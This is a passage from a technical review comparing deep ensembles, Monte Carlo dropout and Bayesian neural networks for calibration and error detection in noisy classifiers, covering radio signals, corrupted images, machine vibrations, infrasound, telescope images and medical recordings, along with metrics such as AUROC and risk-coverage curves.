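A fairer test would begin with stronger versions of the single CNN and the BNN. An engineer could fit a temperature for Yang and Sahay's CNN using signals held out at every noise level. The ensemble should get the same correction after averaging. Comparing the ensemble with a larger CNN that uses a similar total amount of computation would show whether the benefit comes from having several networks or from having more weights.

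The simplest BNN would keep the same layers and change only how the weights are treated. Yang and Sahay's CNN already contains dropout, so leaving it on during testing would turn one of the trained networks into a Monte Carlo dropout model without further training. A Laplace approximation on the last layer could also start from the trained CNN. Testing at least two approximations would reduce the risk of blaming Bayesian averaging for the faults of one poor implementation. Each should use the same number of predictions as the ensemble, or a measure of disagreement that doesn't shrink as predictions are added.

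For each noise level, the results should include the ECE and the number and accuracy of answers above 80% confidence. They should also include a direct measure of how well confidence, entropy and disagreement rank right answers above wrong ones. Several complete training runs would show which differences are larger than chance. If each ensemble contains 15 networks, five runs require training 75, which should be feasible on the smaller dataset.

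Testing the three models on unseen noise requires leaving the lowest signal-to-noise ratios out of their training. An engineer could then compare their results at those ratios with those of models trained on the full range. If the ensemble's disagreement is high only when the ratios were left out, the disagreement is a response to unfamiliar noise. If it is equally high in both cases, it may reflect overfitting. Changes to the channel are worth testing separately. In Nourolahi and Ghasemi's simulations, a single classifier's ECE rose from 4.5% in familiar conditions to 7.6% in unfamiliar ones.

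The signals also need updating. DeepSig now offers the RadioML datasets for historical and educational use and recommends that researchers create their own from real data. Newer simulated datasets could be a first step. *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Joint Wireless Signal Enhancement and Recognition* (2025) uses RML22, a more realistic successor to the 2016 dataset, with ten modulations and 21 noise levels. Boegner, Gulati and colleagues considered the existing datasets too uniform to predict real-world performance, and in *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification* they introduced five million simulated signals from 53 classes. To test on real transmissions, an engineer could record clean signals and add measured receiver noise in known amounts. This would provide labelled examples at −10 dB without a simulated channel.

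## Do the results carry over to images, machines and other sensors?

Ensembles also do well outside radio. They came first in most tests on corrupted photographs in 2019, and they detected added noise best in a 2024 test on motor vibrations. But Monte Carlo dropout sometimes has a lower expected calibration error than ensembles, and variational inference did best on rotated digits. Some of these studies test unseen noise, which Yang and Sahay's radio comparison did not.

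### Corrupted photographs

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on test photographs corrupted in 16 ways, including noise and blur, at five strengths each. They only flipped and cropped the pictures during training, so the classifiers had not seen any of the corruptions. They used a 20-layer residual network for the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for the photographs of ImageNet.

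They tested an ordinary softmax network with and without temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and an ensemble of ten networks. They also tried two faster methods that apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. The next table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of each method's ECE on the corrupted pictures.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
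|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Dropout, last layer only | 6.9% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Variational inference | 2.9% | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – | – |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 5.8% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 6.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |
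| Ensemble of ten | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

The ensemble's advantage was largest under the most damaging corruptions. At the upper quartile on ImageNet, its ECE was less than half that of dropout, the next best method. Under milder corruption the two were close, and at the lower quartile dropout was slightly ahead on both datasets.

Temperature scaling helped less as conditions got worse. On ImageNet it reduced the single network's ECE by 46% at the lower quartile, 29% at the median and 21% at the upper quartile. Ovadia and colleagues had fitted the temperature on clean pictures, and it was probably too low for badly corrupted ones. The radio classifier frozen at 10 dB has the same problem. In another experiment, networks predicted whether people would click on an advert. When researchers replaced some of the input categories with random ones, temperature scaling raised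 the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%.

On ImageNet, dropout reduced the median ECE from 10.2% to 4.3% but gave worse scores on both proper scoring rules. The median negative log-likelihood (NLL) rose from 2.91 for the single network to 3.05, and the Brier score (not divided by the number of classes) rose from 0.733 to 0.754. Dropout therefore brought confidence closer to accuracy without improving the predictions overall. The ensemble improved all three measures, with an NLL of 2.45 and a Brier score of 0.667.

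These figures pool all 16 corruptions, so they don't show how the methods rank under Gaussian noise alone. The ranking could differ, since Bayesian neural networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were less accurate than a single network under noise but more accurate on rotated digits.

Most of the ensemble's improvement came from the first five networks, although adding more, up to 50, still helped. Ovadia and colleagues also doubled the number of filters in a single network, but this didn't improve its accuracy or calibration under medium and strong corruption. They took this as evidence that an ensemble's benefit doesn't come only from its size. Abe and colleagues later found a larger single network that matched an ensemble of four, so whether an ensemble outperforms a larger single network may depend on which network it is compared with.

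These residual networks are now old designs. By 2021, researchers had found that some newer image classifiers, such as Vision Transformers, were better calibrated, so an ensemble may improve their calibration less. In their 2026 review, de Jong and colleagues still describe deep ensembles as state of the art for a wide range of uncertainty tasks in computer vision.

### Where variational inference won and where it failed

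Ovadia and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST's handwritten digits, which they rotated or moved sideways. Variational inference was the least accurate method on unaltered digits, but it had the best Brier score by a wide margin when the digits were heavily rotated or moved far sideways, because it was less confident and made fewer confident mistakes. The researchers warn that the ranking on MNIST doesn't reflect the methods' ranking on their other datasets.

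On CIFAR-10, they could train the method only after making one layer in each residual branch Bayesian, removing batch normalisation and changing the activation function. Its Brier score at the upper quartile was 0.604, second to the ensemble's 0.572. They found it difficult to make the method work on ImageNet at all.

On the advert data, variational inference failed. Its NLL was 7.48 at all three quartiles, while the ensemble's median was 0.55. About 25% of the examples were clicks, so a model that always predicted 25% would score about 0.56. The variational model's score didn't change with the amount of corruption, which suggests that its predictions didn't depend on the input. Its Brier score of 0.512 is about what a model would get by predicting "no click" every time with near certainty. This is evidence of failed training rather than of a weakness in Bayesian averaging.

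Dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble on the advert data once the researchers had randomised more than 60% of the categories, so the ensemble did not always do best there either.

### Faults in a rotating machine

A damaged bearing changes how a machine vibrates, so a classifier can learn to identify the fault from a short recording. Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery*, trained classifiers on recordings from a test motor with a healthy bearing or one of five faults. They then added noise to a fifth of the test recordings, at signal-to-noise ratios of 5, 0 and −5 dB. Because the training data contained no added noise, the noise causes epistemic as well as aleatoric uncertainty, although they describe this as a test of aleatoric uncertainty.

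They compared four models:

- a convolutional network with a recurrent layer, which uses Monte Carlo dropout and averages ten predictions
- a BNN with distributions over the weights of its fully connected layers only, which also averages ten predictions
- an ensemble of four convolutional networks with the same design
- an ensemble of four networks with two different designs

Each model flagged a recording as untrustworthy if its predictive entropy was above a threshold. Jalayer and colleagues set this threshold at the upper quartile of the entropies for clean recordings plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. The table gives the share of recordings that each model flagged, averaged over Gaussian, impulse, Rayleigh and Weibull noise.

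| Model | Clean | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10% | 26% | 47% | 74% |
| BNN | 10% | 25% | 50% | 79% |
| Ensemble, one design | 19% | 56% | 76% | 89% |
| Ensemble, two designs | 10% | 54% | 80% | 94% |

Entropy rose with the noise in all four models, unlike in the radio classifier frozen at 10 dB. In Jalayer and colleagues' results, noisy recordings were easier to separate from clean ones at lower signal-to-noise ratios, although they write the opposite in their conclusion. The ensemble with two designs flagged far more noisy recordings than dropout or the BNN, with about the same share of false alarms. With Gaussian noise alone at 0 dB, it flagged 84%, compared with 49% for dropout and 47% for the BNN.

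Jalayer and colleagues also chose a second threshold using both noisy and clean recordings, and it gave a similar result. At −5 dB, the two ensembles flagged 80% and 89% of noisy recordings, compared with 66% and 70% for the other two models. The ensembles also raised fewer false alarms. To test the models on unknown faults, Jalayer and colleagues left one condition at a time out of training. With the first threshold, the ensembles flagged 94% and 98% of recordings of the missing condition, compared with about 70% for dropout and the BNN.

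All the models failed to flag many recordings at 5 dB, but this may not be a weakness. Jalayer and colleagues count every noisy recording as untrustworthy, and they don't report how often the models classified noisy recordings correctly. If a network can still identify the machine fault at 5 dB, it doesn't need to flag the recording. The ensembles were therefore the best at detecting noise, but not necessarily at detecting their own mistakes.

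The models also differ in architecture, not only in how they estimate uncertainty. Only the dropout model and half of the networks in the second ensemble have a recurrent layer, and there is no ordinary single network for comparison. The BNN was already uncertain about some clean recordings, which put its first threshold at an entropy of 0.30, compared with 0.0002 for the ensemble with one design. Noisy recordings therefore stood out only if they made the BNN very uncertain. A better-trained BNN might have had a lower threshold and detected more of the noise.

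The clean test recordings were unusually easy. Jalayer and colleagues cut each long recording into pieces of 512 samples that start 200 samples apart, so each piece overlaps the two before it and the two after it. They put a random 70% of the pieces in the training set. The chance that none of a piece's four neighbours is in the training set is about $0.3^4$, or 0.8%, so around 99% of test pieces share samples with a training piece. This overlap probably lowers the entropy of clean test recordings and makes noise easier to detect. Clean recordings from another motor could cause more false alarms.

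The ensembles took almost three times as long to train as the other two models. But they made predictions more than twice as fast, because they ran four networks while the others averaged ten predictions.

### Infrasound from explosions and earthquakes

Infrasound is sound below 20 Hz, too low for people to hear. It can travel thousands of kilometres, and monitoring stations use it to detect nuclear tests. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Uncertainty-Aware Classification of Infrasound Events* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three convolutional networks with Bayesian versions of the same designs, trained by variational inference. The data were 2,306 recordings of 595 events: nuclear tests, chemical explosions, volcanic eruptions, rocket launches, earthquakes and lightning.

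Wind and the atmosphere had already distorted these recordings, and the researchers added no noise. The training recordings contain the same kinds of disturbance, so the noise counts as broadly seen. Because several stations may record the same event, Yin and colleagues kept all the recordings of an event together, in either the training or the test data. This avoids the kind of overlap found in the motor study.

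| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Bayesian | Brier score, class-weighted | Brier score, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 94.6% | 97.3% | 0.096 | 0.057 |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 98.8% | 0.162 | 0.094 |
| 4Conv3Fc, their own design | 96.5% | 99.1% | 0.090 | 0.064 |

The Bayesian versions were more accurate in every case, which fits the expectation that averaging over weights helps most when training data are scarce. AlexNet, which Yin and colleagues consider too large for so little data, improved the most. Gains for individual classes are less certain. The test set contained only four rocket launches, for example, so one more correct answer raises accuracy on that class by 25 percentage points.

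The comparison of Brier scores is less fair. The Bayesian networks were compared with networks trained with class weighting, which makes mistakes on rare classes count for more. This improves the detection of rare events but distorts the predicted probabilities. The training set had 867 chemical explosions and 25 rocket launches, so weighting by inverse frequency multiplies the predicted odds of a rocket launch by about 35. If a recording has a 3% chance of being a rocket launch and is otherwise a chemical explosion, a network that perfectly minimised the weighted loss would put the chance of a launch at 52%. An unweighted network might have had a much better Brier score, but Yin and colleagues don't report one.

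The Bayesian AlexNet must also have been underconfident. Its accuracy was 98.8%, but its Brier score of 0.094 is possible only if its average confidence was about 93% or lower. That limit assumes the score wasn't divided by the number of classes, so that a right answer adds at most 100% minus its confidence, and a wrong answer adds at most 2. If the score was divided, the confidence must have been lower still. The network's probabilities were better than those of the class-weighted model, but they weren't calibrated.

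Yin and colleagues used variance to divide each Bayesian network's uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts:

| Bayesian network | Average epistemic estimate | Average aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.249 | 0.122 |
| AlexNet | 0.345 | 0.022 |
| 4Conv3Fc | 0.044 | 0.033 |

They interpret the high epistemic estimate for AlexNet as a sign that the network is too large for the data, which is plausible. But the three networks' aleatoric estimates range from 0.022 to 0.122 for the same recordings. If these estimates measured only the noise and ambiguity in the data, they should be about the same for all three. The epistemic estimates are also a poor guide to errors in individual classes. AlexNet's estimate reached 0.5 for nuclear tests, although the network recognised 97% of them.

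Yin and colleagues did not test an ensemble or a dropout model, and they acknowledge that both are needed to show that the gains come from Bayesian averaging. Their study is good evidence that variational inference can improve a single network on a small dataset, but it doesn't show how BNNs compare with ensembles.

### Real and false detections by a telescope

Astronomers look for exploding stars by subtracting an older image of the sky from a new one. Most of the spots that remain are false detections, due to noise, faulty pixels or poor alignment. In *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to separate real from false detections in images from the Subaru Telescope in Hawaii.

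To avoid labelling thousands of images by hand, the researchers added simulated exploding stars to the images. They labelled these stars as real and every other detection as false, although a few of the others were real. For the test, they labelled 306 objects by hand, using images and brightness measurements from several nights. They gave each detection the label of its object, which produced 4,820 labelled detections. They added no noise to these detections, so the test conditions were similar to those in training.

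| Method | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.453 | 0.074 | 6.33% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 predictions | 0.334 | 0.069 | 4.05% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 0.314 | 0.065 | 5.35% |
| Two networks trained together, with dropout | 0.292 | 0.063 | 3.75% |

The single network came last on all three measures. The ensemble beat dropout on NLL and the Brier score, but dropout had the lower ECE, as it did under mild corruption in the 2019 photographs.

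The best method used two networks. During training, the examples on which each network had the smallest losses were used to train the other, which helped both ignore wrong labels. At test time, the researchers left dropout on in both networks and averaged all the predictions. The 50 networks had all learned from the same wrong labels, and averaging can't remove a mistake they have all learned, so this result doesn't show that two networks are generally better than 50. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues leave open whether the improvement came from training the networks together or from combining a small ensemble with dropout.

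They also tested whether uncertainty rose as the signal-to-noise ratio fell. The ratio here is a detection's brightness divided by its measurement error, not a value in decibels. They used a rank correlation, which is −1 if uncertainty always falls as the ratio rises and zero if there is no trend. The correlation was −0.24 for dropout, −0.29 for the ensemble and −0.30 for the pair of networks, so the trend is in the right direction but weak. The test excluded detections with a ratio below 5, so it doesn't show what happens to the faintest ones.

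The trend was mostly confined to right answers. The correlation between the ensemble's uncertainty and the signal-to-noise ratio was −0.43 for real detections that it recognised and −0.19 for false ones that it rejected. Among its mistakes, the correlation was only −0.03 for false detections that it accepted and −0.11 for real ones that it missed. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore explains little of the uncertainty in wrong answers. This doesn't mean that the ensemble was confident in its mistakes, since its uncertainty could have been high at every noise level. Many false detections come from poor alignment or faulty pixels, which can leave a bright mark.

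### Heart and brain recordings

Ensembles have also done better than dropout on electrocardiograms (ECGs) and other medical recordings under unfamiliar conditions. De Jong and colleagues describe a study by Xia and colleagues that covered irregular heartbeats, breathing problems and the detection of COVID-19 from sound. The researchers changed the data in several ways after training. The ensembles were more accurate than Monte Carlo dropout, and their epistemic uncertainty responded better to the changes.

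For electroencephalograms (EEGs), a closer approximation to the Bayesian posterior may do better than an ensemble. Chetkin and colleagues classified the movements that people imagined making, using a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that estimates gradients from small batches of data. This method outperformed an ensemble when both used the ShallowConvNet network, but there was no statistically significant difference when they used EEGNet. De Jong and colleagues consider such sampling methods ideal for biosignals, because the networks and datasets are small enough to make them practical. They would also accept a diagnosis taking hours or even days longer if this improved the uncertainty estimates.

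That recommendation needs testing with unseen noise, because faithful sampling from the posterior made image classifiers less accurate on noisy images. An ECG network trained on clean recordings could have the same problem if a patient's muscle movements add frequencies that were absent from the training data.

A third method, evidential deep learning, runs a single network only once for each prediction. The network estimates how much evidence there is for each class, and uncertainty is high when no class has much evidence. De Jong and colleagues report that this uncertainty rose with noise in a network that detected heart attacks from ECGs. They also warn that the method has theoretical and practical limitations in representing epistemic uncertainty. Its speed matters for continuous monitoring, where running Monte Carlo dropout 100 times for each prediction may be too slow.

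### Why the ranking changes

The table includes the radio comparison for reference. "Best method" means the best of those tested, which did not always include all three model types.

| Study and data | Noise or other change | Seen in training? | Best method | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Sahay, radio signals | Noise and fading | Seen | Ensemble | NLL and Brier score |
| Ovadia and colleagues, photographs | 16 types of corruption | Unseen | Ensemble | NLL, Brier score, and ECE under strong corruption |
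| Ovadia and colleagues, handwritten digits | Rotation and sideways shifts | Unseen | Variational inference | Brier score |
| Ovadia and colleagues, advert clicks | Random categories | Unseen | Ensemble, then dropout above 60% | Brier score |
| Jalayer and colleagues, motor vibrations | Four types of added noise | Unseen | Ensemble with two designs | Share of noisy recordings flagged |
| Yin and colleagues, infrasound | Natural noise | Broadly seen | Variational inference, no ensemble tested | Accuracy and Brier score |
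| Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues, telescope images | Natural noise and image faults | Broadly seen | Two networks with dropout | NLL, Brier score and ECE |
| Xia and colleagues, heart and breathing recordings | Several changes to the data | Unseen | Ensemble, compared with dropout | Accuracy and response of epistemic uncertainty |
| Chetkin and colleagues, EEGs | Natural noise | Broadly seen | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on one of two designs | Overall performance |

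The choice of measure explains some of the changes. On the telescope images, the ensemble did better than dropout on NLL but worse on ECE. Both measures were computed from the same predictions, so the data and training can't explain the difference. Njieutcheu Tassi (2024), in *Monte Carlo Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, found a similar conflict on four datasets between calibration and separating right answers from wrong ones. Using dropout inside every ensemble member improved the separation but increased the calibration error. Averaging the logits instead of the probabilities reduced the calibration error but made the separation worse. The best method for withholding doubtful answers may therefore not give the most accurate probabilities.

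The quality of the Bayesian approximation also matters. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, dropout throughout the network gave a median ECE of 3.4%, but dropout before the last layer alone gave 13.6%, slightly worse than an ordinary network. The failure of variational inference on the advert data is an even clearer example.

The effect of the data is harder to isolate. Variational inference did better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but the researchers had also changed which layers were Bayesian. The infrasound results suggest that it helps when labelled examples are scarce, but no ensemble was trained on the same recordings, so it is unclear whether ordinary averaging would have helped as much. A method that copes well with rotated digits may fail on noisy ones, or vice versa, because rotation moves a digit's strokes while noise adds patterns that may never have occurred in training.

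## Do the uncertainty scores pick out the wrong answers?

Uncertainty scores usually pick out the wrong answers. A receiver can answer when its uncertainty is low and otherwise abstain, or pass the signal to a slower method or a person. Nearly every score tested raises accuracy when used this way. But in strong noise the improvement is small for any score, because the received signal doesn't determine the class. The averaged confidence of an ensemble is usually among the best scores, and the softmax confidence of a single network is often close behind. Monte Carlo dropout helps some networks and harms others.

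### Measuring error detection

For error detection, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{conf}_{\text{right}} > \text{conf}_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(\text{conf}_{\text{right}} = \text{conf}_{\text{wrong}})$$

The area is 1 if confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 if confidence carries no information about correctness. Pearce and colleagues used the same area for a different task, telling familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

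The other common measure is based on a curve of the error rate against the share answered. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports both measures. To draw the curve, an evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, accepts them one at a time, and records the error rate among those accepted so far. Researchers call it the risk–coverage curve, where "coverage" means the share answered, not the coverage of prediction sets.

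Suppose a receiver classifies ten signals, and seven of its answers are right.

| Signals answered | Confidence in the last one | Last answer | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | Right | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | Right | 0% |
| 3 | 0.91 | Right | 0% |
| 4 | 0.88 | Wrong | 25% |
| 5 | 0.80 | Right | 20% |
| 6 | 0.74 | Right | 17% |
| 7 | 0.66 | Right | 14% |
| 8 | 0.58 | Wrong | 25% |
| 9 | 0.51 | Right | 22% |
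| 10 | 0.40 | Wrong | 30% |

There are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76. The area under the curve is the average of the last column, 15%. It would have been 6.5% if all three mistakes had come last, and a random order would give 30% on average.

This area depends on accuracy as well as ranking, because a classifier that makes fewer mistakes has a lower curve. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) therefore subtracts the area for a perfect ranking, which leaves an excess of 8.8 percentage points here.

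Researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends the area under the error curve because it takes accuracy into account. A method that changes the network also changes which answers are wrong. If it adds errors that are easy to detect, the AUROC can rise even though the system has become worse.

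*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives a counterexample similar to the imaginary receivers A and B. Its model A is right 95% of the time but has the same confidence in every answer. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but all its wrong answers have lower confidence than its right ones. A has the better area, at 5% against 23% for B, but B has the better AUROC, at 1 against 0.5 for A.

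An engineer who knows the highest error rate the system can tolerate can avoid this choice by reporting the largest share of signals the receiver can answer without exceeding that rate. With a limit of 15%, the receiver in the table could answer seven of its ten signals.

### The limit set by noise

In the example where a sender transmits +1 or −1 in Gaussian noise, the exact probabilities give the best possible ranking of answers by how likely they are to be wrong. The table shows how well this ranking separates wrong answers from right ones.

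| SNR | Accuracy, all answers | Most confident half | Most confident tenth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.998 |
| 0 dB | 84.1% | 96% | 99.5% | 0.80 |
| −10 dB | 62.4% | 69% | 79% | 0.60 |

At −10 dB, the receiver's most confident tenth of answers are for signals with an absolute value above about 5.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 3.16, so when the sender transmits +1, the received value is above 5.5 about 7.9% of the time and below −5.5 about 2.1% of the time. The receiver is therefore right in 79% of these answers. Even the most confident 1% of its answers are right only 87% of the time. To reach 95% accuracy, it could answer only about one signal in 55,000.

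An ensemble or a Bayesian neural network (BNN) could at best match these figures. An AUROC of 0.60 at −10 dB could therefore come from a poor uncertainty score or a perfect one, and it can't be compared with an AUROC of 0.80 at 0 dB.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) separate this limit from faults that an engineer can correct. They start from the gap between a classifier's accuracy when it answers a given share of inputs and the accuracy it would have if it ranked all its mistakes last. They prove that noise in the data, the limits of the model and errors in the ranking together account for this gap, apart from chance variation in a finite test set. Imperfect training and changed conditions can widen it further. For the exact classifier at −10 dB with a tenth of signals answered, the gap is 21 percentage points, all of it due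 to noise. The excess area has the same weakness, since even a perfect classifier cannot bring it to zero when the signals are noisy.

### How pooling noise levels misleads

Most studies calculate one AUROC for a whole test set. When the test set contains many noise levels, a score can get a high AUROC just by separating clean signals from noisy ones. The following example compares four scores on a hypothetical test set with half the signals at 10 dB and half at −10 dB.

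| Score | AUROC at 10 dB | AUROC at −10 dB | AUROC, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact confidence, noise level known | 0.998 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Noise level only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Confidence frozen at 10 dB | 0.998 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| The same, with inputs scaled to unit power | 0.998 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The second score gives every signal at 10 dB one value and every signal at −10 dB a lower one, so it can't distinguish between signals at the same noise level. Its pooled AUROC is still 0.81, almost as high as that of the exact probabilities, because nearly all the mistakes occur at −10 dB. Someone who saw only this figure might wrongly conclude that the score detects individual mistakes.

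At each noise level, the frozen classifier ranks the signals as well as the exact probabilities do. But it is often more confident on noisy signals than on clean ones, so when all noise levels are pooled, its AUROC is below 0.5, which is worse than random ranking.

A supervisor that withheld the half of the answers with the lowest frozen confidence would reduce this receiver's accuracy from 81% on all answers to 76% on those it kept, because most of the withheld answers are correct classifications of clean signals. With the exact confidence, accuracy on the more confident half would exceed 99.9%. Scaling every window to the same power improves the ranking, but ranking by noise level alone is still better.

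A pooled AUROC is relevant if the receiver will apply one threshold to a similar mixture of signals, but it changes with the mixture. Separate AUROCs for each signal-to-noise ratio show whether the score finds mistakes among equally noisy signals. Researchers should report both, along with the pooled AUROC for a score based only on the noise level. They should also give the number of mistakes at each level, because there may be too few for a reliable AUROC. With 2,200 test signals at 10 dB, the classifier in this example would make only about two mistakes.

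### Softmax compared with other scores

Jaeger and colleagues compared softmax confidence with dropout and with several methods designed to detect mistakes or unfamiliar inputs. They used six image collections and several kinds of change, including 15 types of corruption at five strengths. None of the specialised methods beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests, whether that confidence came from one ordinary prediction or from an average over 50 dropout predictions.

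The table gives some of their results for the area under the error curve, where lower is better. The corruption figures are averages over the five strengths.

| Network and test data | Softmax | Dropout, averaged softmax | Dropout, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, clean CIFAR-10 | 0.56% | 0.52% | 0.57% |
| Convolutional network, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 9.3% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
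| Convolutional network, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 28.9% | 26.9% | 28.2% |
| Vision Transformer, clean CIFAR-10 | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Vision Transformer, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.98% | 1.82% | 1.89% |

Dropout helped the convolutional network but almost doubled the area for the Vision Transformer on corrupted pictures. Part of dropout's benefit may come from higher accuracy rather than better ranking, since the area depends on both. Mutual information, which measures disagreement, did worse than the averaged softmax on corrupted pictures with both networks. Jaeger and colleagues didn't test deep ensembles, so their results don't show whether softmax also matches them.

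Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did best when the test pictures belonged to new classes. They did worse than softmax on most other changes, because the network can still classify an unfamiliar picture correctly. *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026) also distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from misclassified ones, in its case for classifiers that identify individual radio transmitters.

Rounding can also make softmax look worse than it is. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a confidence becomes exactly 1 once the top logit leads the others by more than about 17, so all such answers tie. Jaeger and colleagues found that this lowered the Vision Transformer's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.95 to 0.86. In the two-class example, most signals at 10 dB have a logit above 17, so a supervisor could not rank them. Using 64-bit numbers, or dividing the logits by a temperature first, largely avoids the problem.

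Galil and colleagues tested 523 ready-made classifiers on ImageNet photographs. Predictive entropy from 30 Monte Carlo dropout predictions consistently ranked mistakes worse than the same networks' softmax confidence. The differences between networks were large. One Vision Transformer reached 99% accuracy while answering 47% of the pictures, whereas EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach 95% whatever share it answered. Better ranking did not always come with better calibration. Among 33 residual networks, those with a better AUROC tended to have a lower expected calibration error (ECE), but among 28 XCiT transformers they tended to have a higher one.

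Temperature scaling improved how well most of these networks ranked their answers by confidence, although it never changes the chosen class. It can change the order of the answers only when there are three or more classes. Suppose one signal has logits of 4, 3 and −10, and another has logits of 4, 2.2 and 2.2. Their confidences are 73% and 75%. At a temperature of 4, they become 55% and 44%, so the first answer now ranks higher. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the ranking largely unchanged. An ensemble of five networks improved the ranking most.

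Ensembles also did well in other comparisons. *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) found that the two best options for measuring uncertainty about both familiar and new classes were ensembles and single networks trained to make several predictions at once. In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, a 2026 test on photographs of skin lesions, an ensemble had the lowest ECE on both tasks. But for every method, including the softmax baseline, entropy was higher on pictures that were difficult for more of the models. An ensemble may therefore improve the calibration of the probabilities more than it improves the ranking of inputs by uncertainty.

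The choice of score within an ensemble also matters. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to recognise cancer in ultrasound images. They used mutual information to decide which cases needed a radiologist, but the averaged softmax confidence and the variance between networks both ranked mistakes better. This is to be expected on familiar data, where the networks can agree that a case is ambiguous.

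On brain scans used to diagnose Parkinson's disease, a different kind of ensemble caught more mistakes than ordinary averaging. Budenkotte, Apostolova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated identification of uncertain cases in deep learning-based classification*, trained one group of networks to miss as few abnormal scans as possible and another to raise as few false alarms as possible. They flagged a scan when the two groups disagreed. This flagged 4.3% of the test scans, including 90% of the mistakes, and accuracy on the rest was 99.8%. With the same share flagged, softmax-style confidence, dropout and averaging over more networks caught between 40% and 80% of the mistakes. The main classifier made only ten mistakes on these 490 scans, so the new method caught nine and the others caught four to eight, but two further datasets gave similar results.

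### Thresholds in unfamiliar conditions

Even with a good ranking, the engineer still has to work out where to set the threshold. Weiss and Tonella chose thresholds that would reject about 10% of the right answers on clean pictures, and applied them to corrupted ones. They compared a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of 50 networks, and a BNN trained with Flipout, a form of variational inference. The next table gives their results for softmax confidence, averaged where a method makes several predictions.

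| Method | Corrupted digits, accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy of those answers | Corrupted traffic signs, accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76% | 49% | 96% | 78% | 70% | 97% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75% | 49% | 96% | 78% | 65% | 98% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 75% | 46% | 96% | 80% | 63% | 99% |
| BNN, Flipout | 71% | 51% | 93% | 75% | 63% | 97% |

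The single network answered 88% of the clean digits but 49% of the corrupted ones, so the unfamiliar corruption did lower its softmax confidence. The network did almost as well as the ensemble with a fiftieth of the computation.

Weiss and Tonella rank ensembles first overall, but this depends on the uncertainty score. They ranked 15 combinations of method and score by the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of inputs answered. The ensemble was clearly best when the score was the share of networks that voted against the chosen class, with an average rank of 2.8. With averaged softmax, its average rank was 6.3, about the same as the single network's 6.2. Votes produce many ties, so the threshold can't always match the intended rejection rate. On corrupted digits, the ensemble with the voting score answered 65% of the pictures at 91% accuracy, instead of 46% at 96%. Its better rank therefore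 partly reflects a more lenient threshold. The BNN ranked last with every score, though Weiss and Tonella had simply replaced ordinary layers with Bayesian ones, which they warn against doing without careful tuning.

Abstaining more often in unfamiliar conditions is safe, but it can make a system useless. Sadib and colleagues' system referred 31% of its own test images to a radiologist. When they applied it unchanged to images from another collection, it referred 84%, and its ECE rose from 1.4% to 19%.

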